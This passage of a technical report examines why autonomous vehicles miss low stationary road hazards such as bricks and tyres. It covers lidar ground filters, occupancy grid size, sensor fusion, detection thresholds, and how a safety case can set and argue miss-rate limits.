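Several 2026 methods try to reduce the error in the ground model itself. *LOGOS* (Ming, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for small obstacles. The method places overlapping square windows over the lidar points, 4 m wide on roads and 12 m wide off-road, and fits a flat patch to the points in each. It rejects patches that don't continue the surface accepted so far, since they probably contain an obstacle. For each point, it then blends the heights above nearby patches, measured at right angles to the local surface so that a slope doesn't distort them. Points count as obstacles if they are more than 5 cm above or below the surface on roads, or more than 15 cm off-road.

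Rejecting bad patches is the most important step. Without it, F1 fell from 0.960 to 0.692 on roads and from 0.955 to 0.176 off-road, because obstacles became part of the surface used to measure them.

Ming and colleagues tested the method on 1,270 hand-labelled scans from city roads and a mine. In the table, the first F1 column covers all obstacle points, including kerbs, on relatively flat roads. The second covers small raised obstacles in the middle of the driving area and combines road and mine data. The last column shows computing time per road scan.

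| Method | All obstacles, flat roads | Small obstacles in the driving area | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GndNet (neural network) | 0.486 | 0.158 | 26 ms |
| Single plane | 0.811 | 0.200 | 77 ms |
| Patchwork++ | 0.808 | 0.363 | 4 ms |
| TA-TOS | 0.956 | 0.593 | 63 ms |
| LOGOS | 0.966 | 0.676 | 57 ms |

LOGOS scores much higher than Patchwork++ and can still process ten scans a second. But an overall score can be misleading, since its score is almost perfect on whole scenes but only 0.676 on small obstacles in the vehicle's path. If LOGOS missed as many obstacle points as it falsely reported, it would miss about a third of them. It wouldn't necessarily miss a third of the obstacles, because a few remaining points may be enough to report one.

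LOGOS also performed well on sparse data. Thinning the road scans from 115 to 0.9 points per square metre reduced its F1 only to 0.883, while TA-TOS's F1 fell from 0.951 to 0.146. This shows that LOGOS can estimate the road from few points, but not that it can find a brick. A brick covers about 0.02 m², so at that density it would usually have no points left. The score counts only the points that remain, so an obstacle that lost all its points cannot count as a miss.

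Other 2026 results are harder to apply to low hazards. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 97.7% for ground points on SemanticKITTI, a standard set of street scans, and Li and Schwieger report 96.8%. Zhang and colleagues recognise that low obstacles can disturb the fit of local planes, and their method gives higher points less weight, but the overall score doesn't measure how many low obstacles remain after the ground is removed.

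### Grid cells taller than the object

Many newer systems predict occupancy without a separate ground filter. A neural network divides the space around the vehicle into cubes and labels each as free or as containing a class such as road or car. The benchmark used in *DualPathOcc* (2026) has cubes with sides of 40 cm. A brick lying on the road shares its cube with the road surface, and the cube has only one label. The training labels omit the brick if that label is "road", and if it is "object", the planner still can't tell the brick from something 40 cm high.

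During training, *DualPathOcc* weights errors in low cubes up to three times as heavily as normal. This may improve the labels near the ground, but it cannot recover detail smaller than a cube.

Using smaller cubes quickly increases the computation needed. The benchmark covers 80 m by 80 m and a height of 6.4 m, which takes 640,000 cubes. Cubes with 5 cm sides would raise that to about 328 million. A slow robot can use a smaller area. *Monocular 3D Occupancy Perception for Robots on Sidewalks via Hybrid 2D-3D Learning* (2026) tested 5 cm cubes over 10 m by 10 m, which takes 4 million.

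Larger cubes also get higher benchmark scores. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of cubes occupied in both the prediction and the correct answer, divided by the number occupied in either. In the sidewalk study, IoU rose from 20.2% with 5 cm cubes to 41.2% with 20 cm cubes. *An Instance-Centric Panoptic Occupancy Prediction Benchmark for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated scenes, where one method scored 15.2% with 5 cm cubes and 32.6% with 50 cm cubes. For a four-legged robot, *Panoramic Multimodal Semantic Occupancy Prediction for Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that the average score across classes fell from 23.3% to 18.3% when the cubes shrank from 40 to 20 cm.

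These drops can happen even when small cubes represent the road as well as large ones do. Suppose a network places a flat road surface 5 cm too high. With 5 cm cubes, the whole surface is in the wrong layer and its IoU is zero. With 50 cm cubes, the same error puts the surface in the wrong layer only about one time in ten. A developer who chooses the cube size with the best score will therefore tend to choose cubes too large to represent a brick.

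### Laser planes above the object

Many warehouse robots can miss low objects even before software filters the data, because their safety scanners use a single laser plane that passes over those objects. The plane is often no more than 20 cm above the floor so that it crosses a person lying down. The robot manufacturer MiR states in its *Obstacle detection* documentation that the scanners are 20 cm above the floor and that the robot cannot reliably detect pallets or other obstacles below that height.

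A lowered forklift fork is such an obstacle and is heavy and rigid enough to damage the robot. MiR's *General safety precautions* tells operators not to leave empty forklifts where the robot works. The robot also has 3D cameras and proximity sensors, which may detect objects at other heights, but only the laser scanners are safety-rated. An operator who changes the camera filters can make low objects harder to detect without changing the safety-rated system.

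Software can create the same gap with a three-dimensional lidar. Clearpath Robotics' *Collision Avoidance*, a manual for outdoor robots, describes a filter that flattens the point cloud into a two-dimensional map for navigation. The filter's default minimum height is 20 cm. If the robot measures that height from the ground, the map omits everything lower, however many points the lidar recorded.

Nav2's *Ground Terrain Segmentation using 3D Lidar*, a guide for another robot navigation system, uses a minimum obstacle height of 10 cm in its example. It explains that a lower value lets in noise, while a higher one misses small obstacles. Points above the limit must still outweigh the evidence for ground in the same map cell. Suppose each scan gives a cell one obstacle point and two ground points. With the example settings, the obstacle evidence levels off at about 21 and the ground evidence at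 10. If the software calculates confidence as the obstacle's share of the total, it gets 68%, below the required 75%, and the robot never marks the cell as blocked.

One remedy is to add a sensor aimed at the floor. In *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments*, Shih, Mei and colleagues (2025) projected a laser stripe onto the floor and used a camera to look for breaks in it. In laboratory tests with the stripe about 50 cm from the robot, the system detected all medium and large objects. It missed some very thin objects, such as rubber bands and narrow zip ties, in fewer than 5% of trials.

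At that distance, the stripe protects only a robot travelling below about 0.7 m/s, the speed from which it can stop within 50 cm given the half-second delay and 2 m/s² braking assumed earlier. Shih and colleagues also estimated height from the stripe's displacement. Their typical error was 17.8 mm, which is large compared with the 50 mm boundary they use between large objects and small ones, some of which the robot may run over.

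### Testing small patches without a road model

A system can avoid much of the error from a distant ground model by not using one. Pinggera and colleagues did this in 2016 with the stereo test introduced at the start of this report. The test compares a road-like plane with an upright one in each small image patch, so it doesn't require the patch's height above the road elsewhere.

Any plane in front of the cameras predicts where each pixel of the left image should appear in the right one. The software first searches for the road-like plane that makes the two images match best, allowing it to tilt by up to 25° from the reference direction. It then searches for the best upright plane, with an allowance of 45°. For each, it adds up the squared differences in brightness that remain. If those differences have normally distributed noise with variance σ², the test reports an obstacle when

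F_road − F_obstacle > 2σ²·ln γ,

where F is the sum for the best plane of each kind and γ is the designer's threshold. A 0.2° error in the road's slope no longer matters, because the road-like plane can tilt far more than that. The method also works directly on the images, so it avoids some of the noise in a precomputed distance map.

The patch still has to contain enough evidence to distinguish the two planes. With the cameras that Pinggera and colleagues used, and assuming they were 1.5 m above the road, the planes' predictions for a 5 cm obstacle at 20 m differ by up to 0.8 pixels. For a 10 cm object, the difference is 0.64 pixels at 50 m and 0.36 pixels at 90 m, where the object is less than three pixel rows tall. A low object's flat top makes it harder to detect, because the top is parallel to the road and counts as evidence for the road-like plane.

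In one test scene where the road had two kinks, the patch method found a tyre that Stixels and another established stereo method missed, but none of the methods found a low piece of squared timber. Across the test set, the patch method covered about 40% of an obstacle's area on average at a setting that produced three false detections per image. At 20 images a second, that would be 60 false detections a second, so a car would have to check detections over time before braking for them. The finding that the method can detect 5 cm obstacles at 20 m therefore shows that such detection is possible, but does not establish how often the method misses such obstacles.

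Lidar researchers have since turned to local comparisons too. The 2026 method by Palos and García starts with the area just ahead of the vehicle and accepts neighbouring groups of points as ground if they are flat and at nearly the same height. It does not fit a plane to the ground or use a fixed height limit. On 100 labelled scans from two cars, 3.9% of the points it classified as ground belonged to something else, compared with 7.6% for Patchwork++.

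Much of this gain comes from a check for points stacked above a patch of supposed ground, which reveals the foot of a tree, pole or car. A brick is too low to produce a tall stack of points, so the method needs other checks to find it. One rejects points that rise slightly above the surrounding ground. Adding it reduced the share of points wrongly accepted as ground from 7.8% to 3.9%, but the share of real ground recognised also fell, from 95.4% to 93.1%. Even without a road model, the method trades one error against the other.

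In one example scene, the remaining errors were mostly in the first one or two scan lines at the foot of an object. This hardly matters for a tree, because the trunk above is still there, but those may be the only lines that hit a 10 cm object at 50 m.

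## Whether a second sensor or a lower threshold closes the gap

To catch hazards that the software would otherwise miss, developers can add a sensor that works differently or lower the detector's threshold so that it reports an obstacle on weaker evidence. A second sensor helps only with objects that it detects and the first one misses, and a lower threshold causes more false stops.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

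Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras, while Waymo's also carry lidar and radar. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, argued for cameras in 2019 on the grounds that people drive with their eyes and a brain, and that roads are designed for vision. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* reports that Karpathy called lidar "a crutch". Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work, argues that cameras already supply enough information and that the hard part is interpreting it (32cars.ru, 2026). On this view, developers turned to lidar and radar around 2008 because computers could not yet analyse images well. Cost is another argument for cameras. Miller writes that in 2019 a Waymo may have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to a car.

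Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors make cars less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in August 2025, according to Teslarati. Tesla had already switched off the radar in its older cars. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's explanation that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio.

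Waymo argues that software cannot interpret what the sensors never captured. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said that visibility was far better with lidar, cameras and radar together than with any of them missing, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar measures shape, cameras read signs and colours, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. Neither article gives figures for these claims.

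NHTSA's evidence supports Waymo on visibility. The agency is investigating nine incidents in which Tesla's FSD did not recognise in time that glare, fog or dust had impaired its cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD also lost or never detected a vehicle ahead. These incidents are a good reason to want a second sensor in fog, but they show little about whether one would help detect bricks in clear weather.

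Tesla's and Waymo's arguments both have weaknesses for low stationary hazards. Tesla's works when the image contains enough evidence but the software fails to use it, as happened with the larger obstacles that Cercola and colleagues tested. If a mattress looks just like the road, better software can extract little from the image, but a distance measurement would provide different evidence. Waymo's argument requires the lidar beam to hit the object and the software to keep the measurement, and Waymo's cars have collided with chains despite having lidar. Radar adds little because software commonly discards reflections from stationary objects.

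Distance also changes which sensor is more useful. At 23 m, an object 10 cm high and 20 cm wide covers about 150 pixels in the camera from the stopping-distance table and returns about 12 points to a lidar with measurements 0.1° apart in both directions. At 90 m, it covers 10 pixels and returns 0.8 points per scan on average, so some scans contain no points from it. Adding such a lidar could help a lot at city speeds, especially in the dark, but much less on a motorway. *AevaScenes* (2026) reports that even for the objects in its long-range lidar dataset, point counts fall below ten beyond about 150 m.

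### When two detectors miss the same object

Two detectors are independent if a miss by one does not change the chance that the other misses too. If each misses 1% of hazards independently, they both miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats two or more safeguards at once. If a share β of each detector's misses comes from such a cause, and m is the miss rate of each detector, the joint miss rate is

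β·m + [(1 − β)·m]².

With m at 1% and β at a tenth, this gives 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900. Nearly all of that rate comes from the shared cause, so reducing either detector's other misses barely helps. A third detector with the same weakness would only bring the rate down to about 1 in 1,000, whereas three independent detectors would all miss just one hazard in a million.

A shared cause can also make misses more likely without guaranteeing them. Suppose each detector misses 90% of hazards in a difficult 1% of encounters and 0.1% in the rest, or about 1% overall. If the same encounters are difficult for both, they jointly miss about 1 in 120 hazards, even if their errors are independent within each group. If different encounters are difficult for each, they jointly miss about 1 in 53,000, which is fewer than if their errors were independent overall. A second sensor therefore helps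 most when its blind spots differ from the first sensor's, even if its own miss rate is no lower.

The ground model is a likely shared cause of misses. If lidar and stereo software both measure height above the same estimated road, an error in that estimate can make both miss a brick. *TriO* (2026) describes a method that produces obstacle and ground labels for training. It uses the image's label for a lidar point only if the lidar label's confidence is below 0.5 and the image label's confidence is higher. The camera can therefore correct doubtful points, but not a brick that the lidar software confidently labels as ground. A network trained on those labels may learn the same mistake.

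A calibration error can also affect both sensors. If the software's value for the horizontal angle between a camera and a lidar is off by 0.5°, it places a lidar point from 50 m away 44 cm to one side. It could then match a measurement of a 20 cm object with pixels of bare road. If a camera network and a lidar network share a training set, both may lack examples of people lying down. Even if both sensors detect a log, the software may ignore it because of a single rule about what the car can drive over.

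*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the related point that running the same software on a backup computer protects against some faults, but not against an error in the algorithm that both copies share.

### Combining appearance with geometry

*Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, 2016) gives an early measurement of how much two detectors' misses overlap. It combines Pinggera and colleagues' stereo patch method, which uses geometry, with a neural network that uses appearance and context to label pixels as free space, unexpected obstacle or background. On the Lost and Found images, it compares each detector alone with three ways of combining them.

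| Rule for reporting an obstacle | Objects detected | False detections per image |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo alone | 55.4% | 0.573 |
| Network alone | 73.8% | 0.103 |
| Both must report it | 42.1% | 0.009 |
| Either may report it | 84.1% | 0.669 |
| Combined probability | 82.8% | 0.496 |

If the misses had been independent, both detectors would have missed 11.7% of the objects (44.6% × 26.2%). Both actually missed 15.9%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 between their misses. With even this modest correlation, two detectors that each missed 1% of objects would both miss about 1 in 500, compared with 1 in 10,000 if their misses were independent. Some overlap is unsurprising, because both detectors used images from the same cameras and small objects are hard for both to detect.

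The two detectors' false detections hardly overlapped. Accepting reports from either detector produced 0.669 false detections per image, almost the sum of the two separate rates. Adding the second detector therefore brought in nearly all of its false detections but recovered fewer misses than it would have if the two detectors missed objects independently. These results also show why Musk's question about which sensor wins matters, since accepting a report from either sensor increases false stops, while requiring both to agree increases misses.

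Combining the two detectors still helped. On a curved road, the network found two 5 cm obstacles 42 m away that the stereo method missed. The stereo method clearly detected a small child on a toy car, whom the network only partly detected because its training had labeled people as background. Together, the detectors found more than 90% of objects at distances up to 50 m. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is optimistic, because a single matching strip of the image counted as a detection. The network had also trained on other images from Lost and Found, so the obstacles were not entirely unfamiliar.

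*Depth and Image Fusion for Road Obstacle Detection Using Stereo Camera* (2025) also combines stereo depth with colour. Having two kinds of evidence can help, but darkness or a dirty lens may weaken both.

### Camera and lidar fusion since 2025

Lidar and cameras should share fewer weaknesses than two methods that use the same images. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) made this easier to test by publishing lidar and camera recordings of unexpected objects on roads. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) added eight cameras to a lidar anomaly detector and tested it on those recordings. Average precision rose from 30.0% to 35.7%, and the false-positive rate at 95% recall fell from 12.9% to 10.6%.

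The images account for only about half of that gain in average precision, since a control version with the same added network layers but no images reached 33.0%. Another control, which replaced the images with fixed learned values, had a false-positive rate of 10.7%, almost the same as the full system's.

The images also seem to provide general context more than a second view of the object. ReinSeg reduces each camera's image to a grid of 8 × 14 cells. Shifting the images by up to a second relative to the lidar barely changed the result, and images taken at least 25 m away on the same drive still gave an average precision of 35.0%. If the images were helping to confirm individual bricks, using the wrong ones should have made the result much worse.

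At 95% recall, ReinSeg flagged 20.6 million normal points in 1,960 scans, about 250 for every anomalous point it found. It also scores only lidar points within 50 m, so the cameras cannot help it detect an object that fell between the beams.

One result partly supports Musk's concern. Zhang and colleagues limit how much the images can change the lidar features. Without that limit, average precision fell to 18.4%, well below lidar alone. With it, the system still performed better than lidar alone with every camera blacked out. Sensor disagreement can therefore do harm, but the outcome depends heavily on how the software combines their data.

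Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from adding cameras in *DriveOSS*. They recorded objects such as boxes, ladders and wooden boards in clear weather, rain, snow and darkness. Adding cameras to one lidar model raised its score on known classes in ordinary scenes from 35.0% to 48.4%, but its average precision on unknown objects fell with all five scoring methods, in one case from 12.6% to 5.8%. In a second model, cameras raised average precision on unknown objects with all five methods, but never above 1.8%. The lowest false-positive rate at 95% recall, 32.7%, came from a system that used only lidar.

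The models had learned to combine sensors to recognise known classes, which may explain why the cameras helped with cars and people but not with unknown objects. The two studies show that adding cameras does not automatically solve the problem of unknown objects. Neither study reports results by object height, and neither shows how many of the missed low hazards a better way of combining the sensors would detect.

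### A simple detector beside the learned one

Another approach is to run a detector whose limits engineers can calculate. *Perception Simplex* runs a simple lidar method alongside the main driving software to detect obstacles without classifying them. The method follows the lidar points outwards from the vehicle and marks a point as an obstacle if the line from the previous point slopes upwards at more than 10°. If two beams hit an upright face, the line between the two points is vertical, so the method detects the object. If only one beam hits it, that point has to be high enough above the last ground point for the slope to exceed 10°. When the method finds an obstacle in the vehicle's path that the main software missed, it triggers emergency braking.

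Bansal and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the vehicle will avoid every stationary obstacle of at least a chosen height if it stays below

v = √[(a·L)² + 2·a·D] − a·L.

Here a is the deceleration, L is the longest computing delay, and D is the distance at which the method is certain to detect an obstacle of that height, minus a safety margin. In the simulation, the obstacle was the back of a car, 75 cm high, and the limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). That limit implies that detection was certain only within about 21 m, partly because the simulated lidar had 32 beams.

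A finer lidar would do better. The table applies the same detection rule to a lidar 2 m above a level road with beams 0.1° apart. It uses the half-second delay and 6 m/s² braking from the stopping-distance table, with no safety margin.

| Height of upright object | Certain detection up to | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 21 m | 47 km/h |
| 10 cm | 33 m | 61 km/h |
| 25 cm | 76 m | 99 km/h |

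The method may detect these objects farther away, but the guarantee no longer applies. A car at motorway speed therefore could not rely on it to detect a brick, or even something as high as a person lying down.

The guarantee also excludes some objects at any speed. A metal ramp that rises by less than 10° counts as ground. An object may also count as ground if it is closer than the first point where the lidar hits the road, which was 6.7 m away for the roof lidar in Waymo's public dataset. A thin chain can hang between two beams and be missed. Haze can cut the lidar's range to a tenth, and fog can cut it further. The proof covers the separation of obstacles from ground but not the later noise removal, which could delete a brick that returned only one point.

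In 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset, Bansal and colleagues found no missed obstacles among 7,565 that posed a collision risk. A program flagged 163 possible misses, which they attributed to inaccurate labels or to detections split into several parts. The labels mainly cover vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so this result doesn't show how reliably debris is detected.

This kind of checking detector doesn't depend on the learned detector's training set, but both may depend on the same lidar. Waymo describes its onboard validation layer as independent, but doesn't specify whether that layer does its own obstacle detection.

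### The cost of a lower threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold requires no new hardware, but it causes more false stops, which drivers call phantom braking. Ford's cruise-control rule for stationary vehicles was a response to this problem.

The difficulty is that real hazards are rare. Ramos and colleagues reported that their combined-probability system produced one false detection every 2 km in practice. The table scales that rate to their other rules, using the number of false detections per image. It assumes that a car encounters 100 low stationary hazards in a million kilometres and that the miss rates on Lost and Found also hold on ordinary roads.

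| Rule for reporting an obstacle | Hazards missed | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Both must report it | 58 | about 9,000 |
| Network alone | 26 | about 104,000 |
| Combined probability | 17 | 500,000 |
| Either may report it | 16 | about 674,000 |

Each further reduction in misses adds more false detections per miss prevented. Moving from agreement to the network alone prevents 32 misses and adds about 3,000 false detections for each. Moving from the network to the combined probability prevents nine more and adds about 44,000 for each. Many false detections would not make the car brake because they lie outside its path. For the stereo method, they were about a quarter as frequent in the driving corridor as elsewhere in the image. If the same ratio applied to the combined system, about 100,000 false detections would still lie in the car's path, or one every 10 km.

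The best threshold depends on how common hazards are and how much each kind of error costs. For sensor data x, braking has the lower expected cost if

p(x | hazard) / p(x | harmless) > (C_false / C_miss) · P(harmless) / P(hazard),

where C_false is the cost of a false stop and C_miss is the cost of hitting the hazard. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a real hazard and a collision costs 1,000 times as much as a false stop. The data must then be about ten times more probable for a hazard than for something harmless. If a lorry is following closely, a false stop might cost ten times as much, and the required ratio rises to 100. A single fixed threshold cannot suit both situations.

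Ramos and colleagues deliberately assumed a 50% prior probability of an obstacle, although it appeared to be below 1% in their images. A 1% prior would have required about 99 times stronger evidence for the same decision. Their assumption favours detecting hazards, but it also helps explain why the system produced so many false detections.

Waiting for several images to agree can prevent some false stops, but it leaves less distance for braking. A vehicle moving at 30 m/s travels 9 m while it captures three extra images at ten per second.

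A car can also slow gently on weak evidence and save hard braking for stronger evidence. Slowing from 30 to 25 m/s cuts its stopping distance from 90 to about 65 m. A 10 cm object covers almost twice as many pixels at 65 m as at 90 m, so the detector has more evidence before the car has to brake hard. This works only if the detector picks up something beyond 90 m, and frequent slowing for shadows could still annoy passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

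## What a safety case must argue about missed low hazards

Extra sensors and lower thresholds reduce misses but don't eliminate them, so a manufacturer has to argue that the remaining misses are rare or mild enough to accept. If a driverless taxi operates on city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, on dry and wet roads, its safety case must support the claim that it avoids low stationary hazards in these conditions.

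Read literally, the claim is false, because no system detects every brick. A usable version sets a rate, such as at most one harmful collision with a low stationary hazard per 10 million km. To support it, the manufacturer needs five premises:

1. Engineers have specified which objects count as hazards and how far away the system must report them.
2. The tests cover those objects in the conditions that the taxi will encounter.
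3. The miss rate is below a derived limit in every stratum, which is a group of encounters alike in chosen factors such as height, contrast and distance.
4. The results carry over to public roads and to later versions of the software.
5. Other safeguards catch the remaining misses, or the consequences are tolerable.

### Which objects, and how far away

A manufacturer can make its claim easier to support by defining hazards narrowly. If it counts only objects taller than 20 cm, the safety case doesn't have to account for any of the bricks that the ground filter deletes. Even a list of objects written in good faith will leave something out, such as a gently sloping metal ramp.

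The best approach is to define a hazard by its consequences. For an autonomous taxi, a hazard is any motionless object that could burst a tyre, damage the vehicle or injure someone at the speeds the taxi is allowed to drive. The safety case must then give a reason for each exclusion, such as plastic bags, so that a reviewer can challenge it. Otherwise, a height limit could exclude the objects that are hardest to detect without anyone having to justify it.

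The required distance depends on the worst conditions in which the taxi operates. With the half-second delay assumed throughout, it needs 23 m to stop on a dry road but 39 m on a wet road where it can brake at only 3 m/s². Tests that show detection at 25 m therefore support the claim only for dry roads.

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that new UN rules require automated driving to match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. A manufacturer could argue that a competent driver would also hit a dark tyre at night. That argument is hard to check because nobody has counted how many such objects human drivers avoid, so a stated collision rate is a firmer target.

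### Finding the conditions that cause misses

Two international standards cover different causes of dangerous behaviour in cars. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. When a ground filter with a 20 cm threshold deletes a brick, it is working as specified, so the miss falls under ISO 21448.

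That standard uses the term "triggering conditions" for operational situations in which the driving software fails to mitigate a hazard as intended (Wagner and Carlan, 2024, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*). A dark tyre on wet asphalt or a plank just beyond a crest could be one. Developers have to identify as many of these conditions as they can, reduce the risk from each, and limit the risk from those they have not identified.

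The obvious objection is that there are too many combinations to test. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a stop-sign detector and lists six features that could affect it, including rain, fog and glare. Each has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations. Adding five object heights, four colours and four distances would raise the number to 138,240, and the list would still leave out any condition nobody had thought of.

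The manufacturer can reply that the known causes of misses show where to concentrate testing. A ground filter is most likely to fail near its height threshold and where the slope changes, while a segmentation network is most likely to fail where the object resembles asphalt. Testing closely around those limits should reveal more misses than spreading the same effort evenly. It can't rule out unknown triggering conditions, so the safety case must also allow for them.

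An overall test score is a poor way to find such weaknesses. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues examined a pedestrian detector using 383 street images from Munich. They selected ten internal features that responded to people's lower bodies. These were active for 80% to 85% of pedestrians in ordinary images, but for only 5% to 25% when they masked each person's lower half. Counting missed pedestrians would not have revealed this dependence on legs. A detector of low hazards might similarly depend on the shadow beneath an object and still do well in every test held in sunshine.

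### Recording doubts as defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim in a safety case might be false or poorly supported. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for Britain's defence research laboratory, took the idea from informal logic. They suggest trying to refute the claim with a counter-case, because people who want a system approved may overlook its faults. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) includes a systematic search for defeaters in its method, partly because conventional safety cases had struggled with machine learning.

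One defeater for the taxi is that the ground filter deletes the object before the detector receives it. Suppose the manufacturer's evidence is that the detector found 99% of the hazards in a test. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types of defeater, and the deletion problem can take the form of any of them:

- **Rebutting:** there is reason to think the claim is false. A recording shows that the filter deleted a plank and the taxi drove over it.
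- **Undermining:** the evidence is unreliable. The testers labelled only objects that still had lidar points after filtering, so a deleted object could never count as a miss.
- **Undercutting:** the conclusion does not follow from the evidence. The 99% is correct for objects that reach the detector, but the claim concerns objects on the road.

A detector's high detection rate doesn't show that the taxi rarely misses hazards, because the rate excludes objects lost before they reach the detector. Suppose testers place 1,000 hazards in the taxi's path. The lidar records 990, the filter keeps 900 of those, and the detector reports 891. The detector has found 99% of the objects it received, but the taxi has missed almost 11% of the hazards.

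A safety case is incomplete until its developers have either refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). To refute this defeater, the manufacturer could run raw sensor recordings through the complete software and show that enough of the hazards in every stratum remain in its output. It could also add a route that bypasses the filter. Autoware already has such a route, but its validator can still delete detections afterwards, so the record has to cover that step too. If the manufacturer accepts some deletions as a residual doubt, it should count them in the miss rate.

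Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defeater Cards* that engineers still record defeaters inconsistently and without documentation standards, and they propose a structured card for each defeater. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers a checklist of types drawn from published cases, but leaves testing it with users to future work. Both should help reviewers, but a general checklist is unlikely to mention ground filters, so someone who knows the software has to think of that problem first.

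### From a vehicle-level limit to a perception requirement

A perception team can't work out from a collision limit alone how good its detector has to be. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two sample claims from templates by Bloomfield and colleagues. One limits a vehicle to 89 crashes per million miles, and the other requires a detector to identify traffic lights in 87% of images that contain them. The templates don't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

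Salay and colleagues' own template links the two levels by multiplying probabilities. For each dangerous scenario i,

P(crash in scenario i) = E_i · M_i · C_i.

E_i is how often the scenario occurs. M_i is the chance that perception makes a dangerous series of errors during it, and C_i is the chance that those errors cause a crash. The total over all scenarios, plus an allowance for scenarios that nobody identified, must stay within the vehicle's limit. M_i is then divided by the conditions that affect perception, such as lighting or rain:

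M_i = Σ_j P(condition j) · M_ij.

Salay and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that processes ten frames a second. The tracker forgets an object after nine consecutive misses, and in the worst case the car then crashes after another five frames, or half a second, without braking. A dangerous series therefore contains at least 14 misses among the 55 frames of the approach. On street recordings, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. After allowing for sampling error, they used rates of 6.7% and 11.0%, respectively.

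The result was an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame, or about one crash per 5,000 km, which is far too many for a real taxi. But the example was meant to demonstrate the method, and it assumed a stopped car at every intersection and a crash after every dangerous series. Crowded scenes contributed 89% of the total, although they made up only 3.5% of the data and the detector missed slightly fewer cars in them. Their share was so high because the team had only 67 crowded frames to test, which made the allowance for error large. More test data could have lowered the limit without any change to the detector.

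The same reasoning gives limits on the miss rate for low hazards. The table divides the taxi's allowance of one harmful collision per 10 million km among four strata. It uses the earlier assumption of 100 hazards per million km, or 1,000 over that distance, and the other inputs are also illustrative. For each stratum, the highest acceptable miss rate is its share of the allowance divided by the product of the number of encounters and the chance that a miss does harm.

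| Stratum | Encounters | Chance that a miss does harm | Share of allowance | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks and other small objects | 600 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.5% |
| Logs, tyres and crates by day | 350 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.2% |
| Logs, tyres and crates at night | 48 | 50% | 0.24 | 1% |
| People lying on the road | 2 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.5% |

The remaining 0.10 is for hazards and conditions that nobody anticipated.

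These limits show a serious weakness in the premise about miss rates. The calculation allows a miss rate five times as high at night as by day, only because night encounters are rarer. A stratum can also meet its limit even if the taxi consistently misses one kind of hazard. If 1% of night encounters involve a dark tyre just beyond a crest, the taxi could miss every one of those tyres and still meet the night limit.

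The best response is to set a maximum miss rate for every stratum, however rare, and to split a stratum when its misses cluster. Missed detections of people need a separate limit, so that detecting bricks well cannot offset failing to detect someone lying in the road. Salay and colleagues allow for this by making parallel arguments for different severity levels. Showing statistically that a system meets such low limits takes many trials.

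### Frames and encounters

Perception teams often measure performance per frame, but the limits in the table apply per encounter. Converting between them requires an assumption about whether misses persist from one frame to the next. Suppose the taxi can first detect a log at 53 m and has to report it by 39 m, and its tracker needs three detections before it reports an object. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the taxi has ten frames to get those three detections.

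If misses in different frames are independent, a detector that finds the log in 70% of frames will miss it in only 0.16% of encounters, which meets the daytime limit. A detector that finds 70% of logs in every frame and the other 30% in none has the same per-frame score but misses the log in 30% of encounters.

Salay and colleagues assume in their example that misses in successive frames are independent, but acknowledge that this fails for unusual cars, because whatever causes one miss is likely to cause the next. Low hazards are mostly unusual objects, and a dark tyre stays dark from frame to frame. The requirement for low hazards should therefore apply to whole encounters, with results for individual frames used only to diagnose problems.

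End-to-end driving models have no separate perception component to which a manufacturer could assign a limit. Japan proposed in October 2026 that regulators consider specific requirements for such systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an index of vehicle-regulation documents. Until regulators set such requirements, a manufacturer could apply the limit to the planned path and count the encounters in which that path does not avoid the hazard.

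### What AMLAS requires at each stage

Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Each of its six stages produces a piece of the argument and its supporting evidence. The table illustrates the stages using the stop-sign detector.

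| Stage | What developers have to do | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
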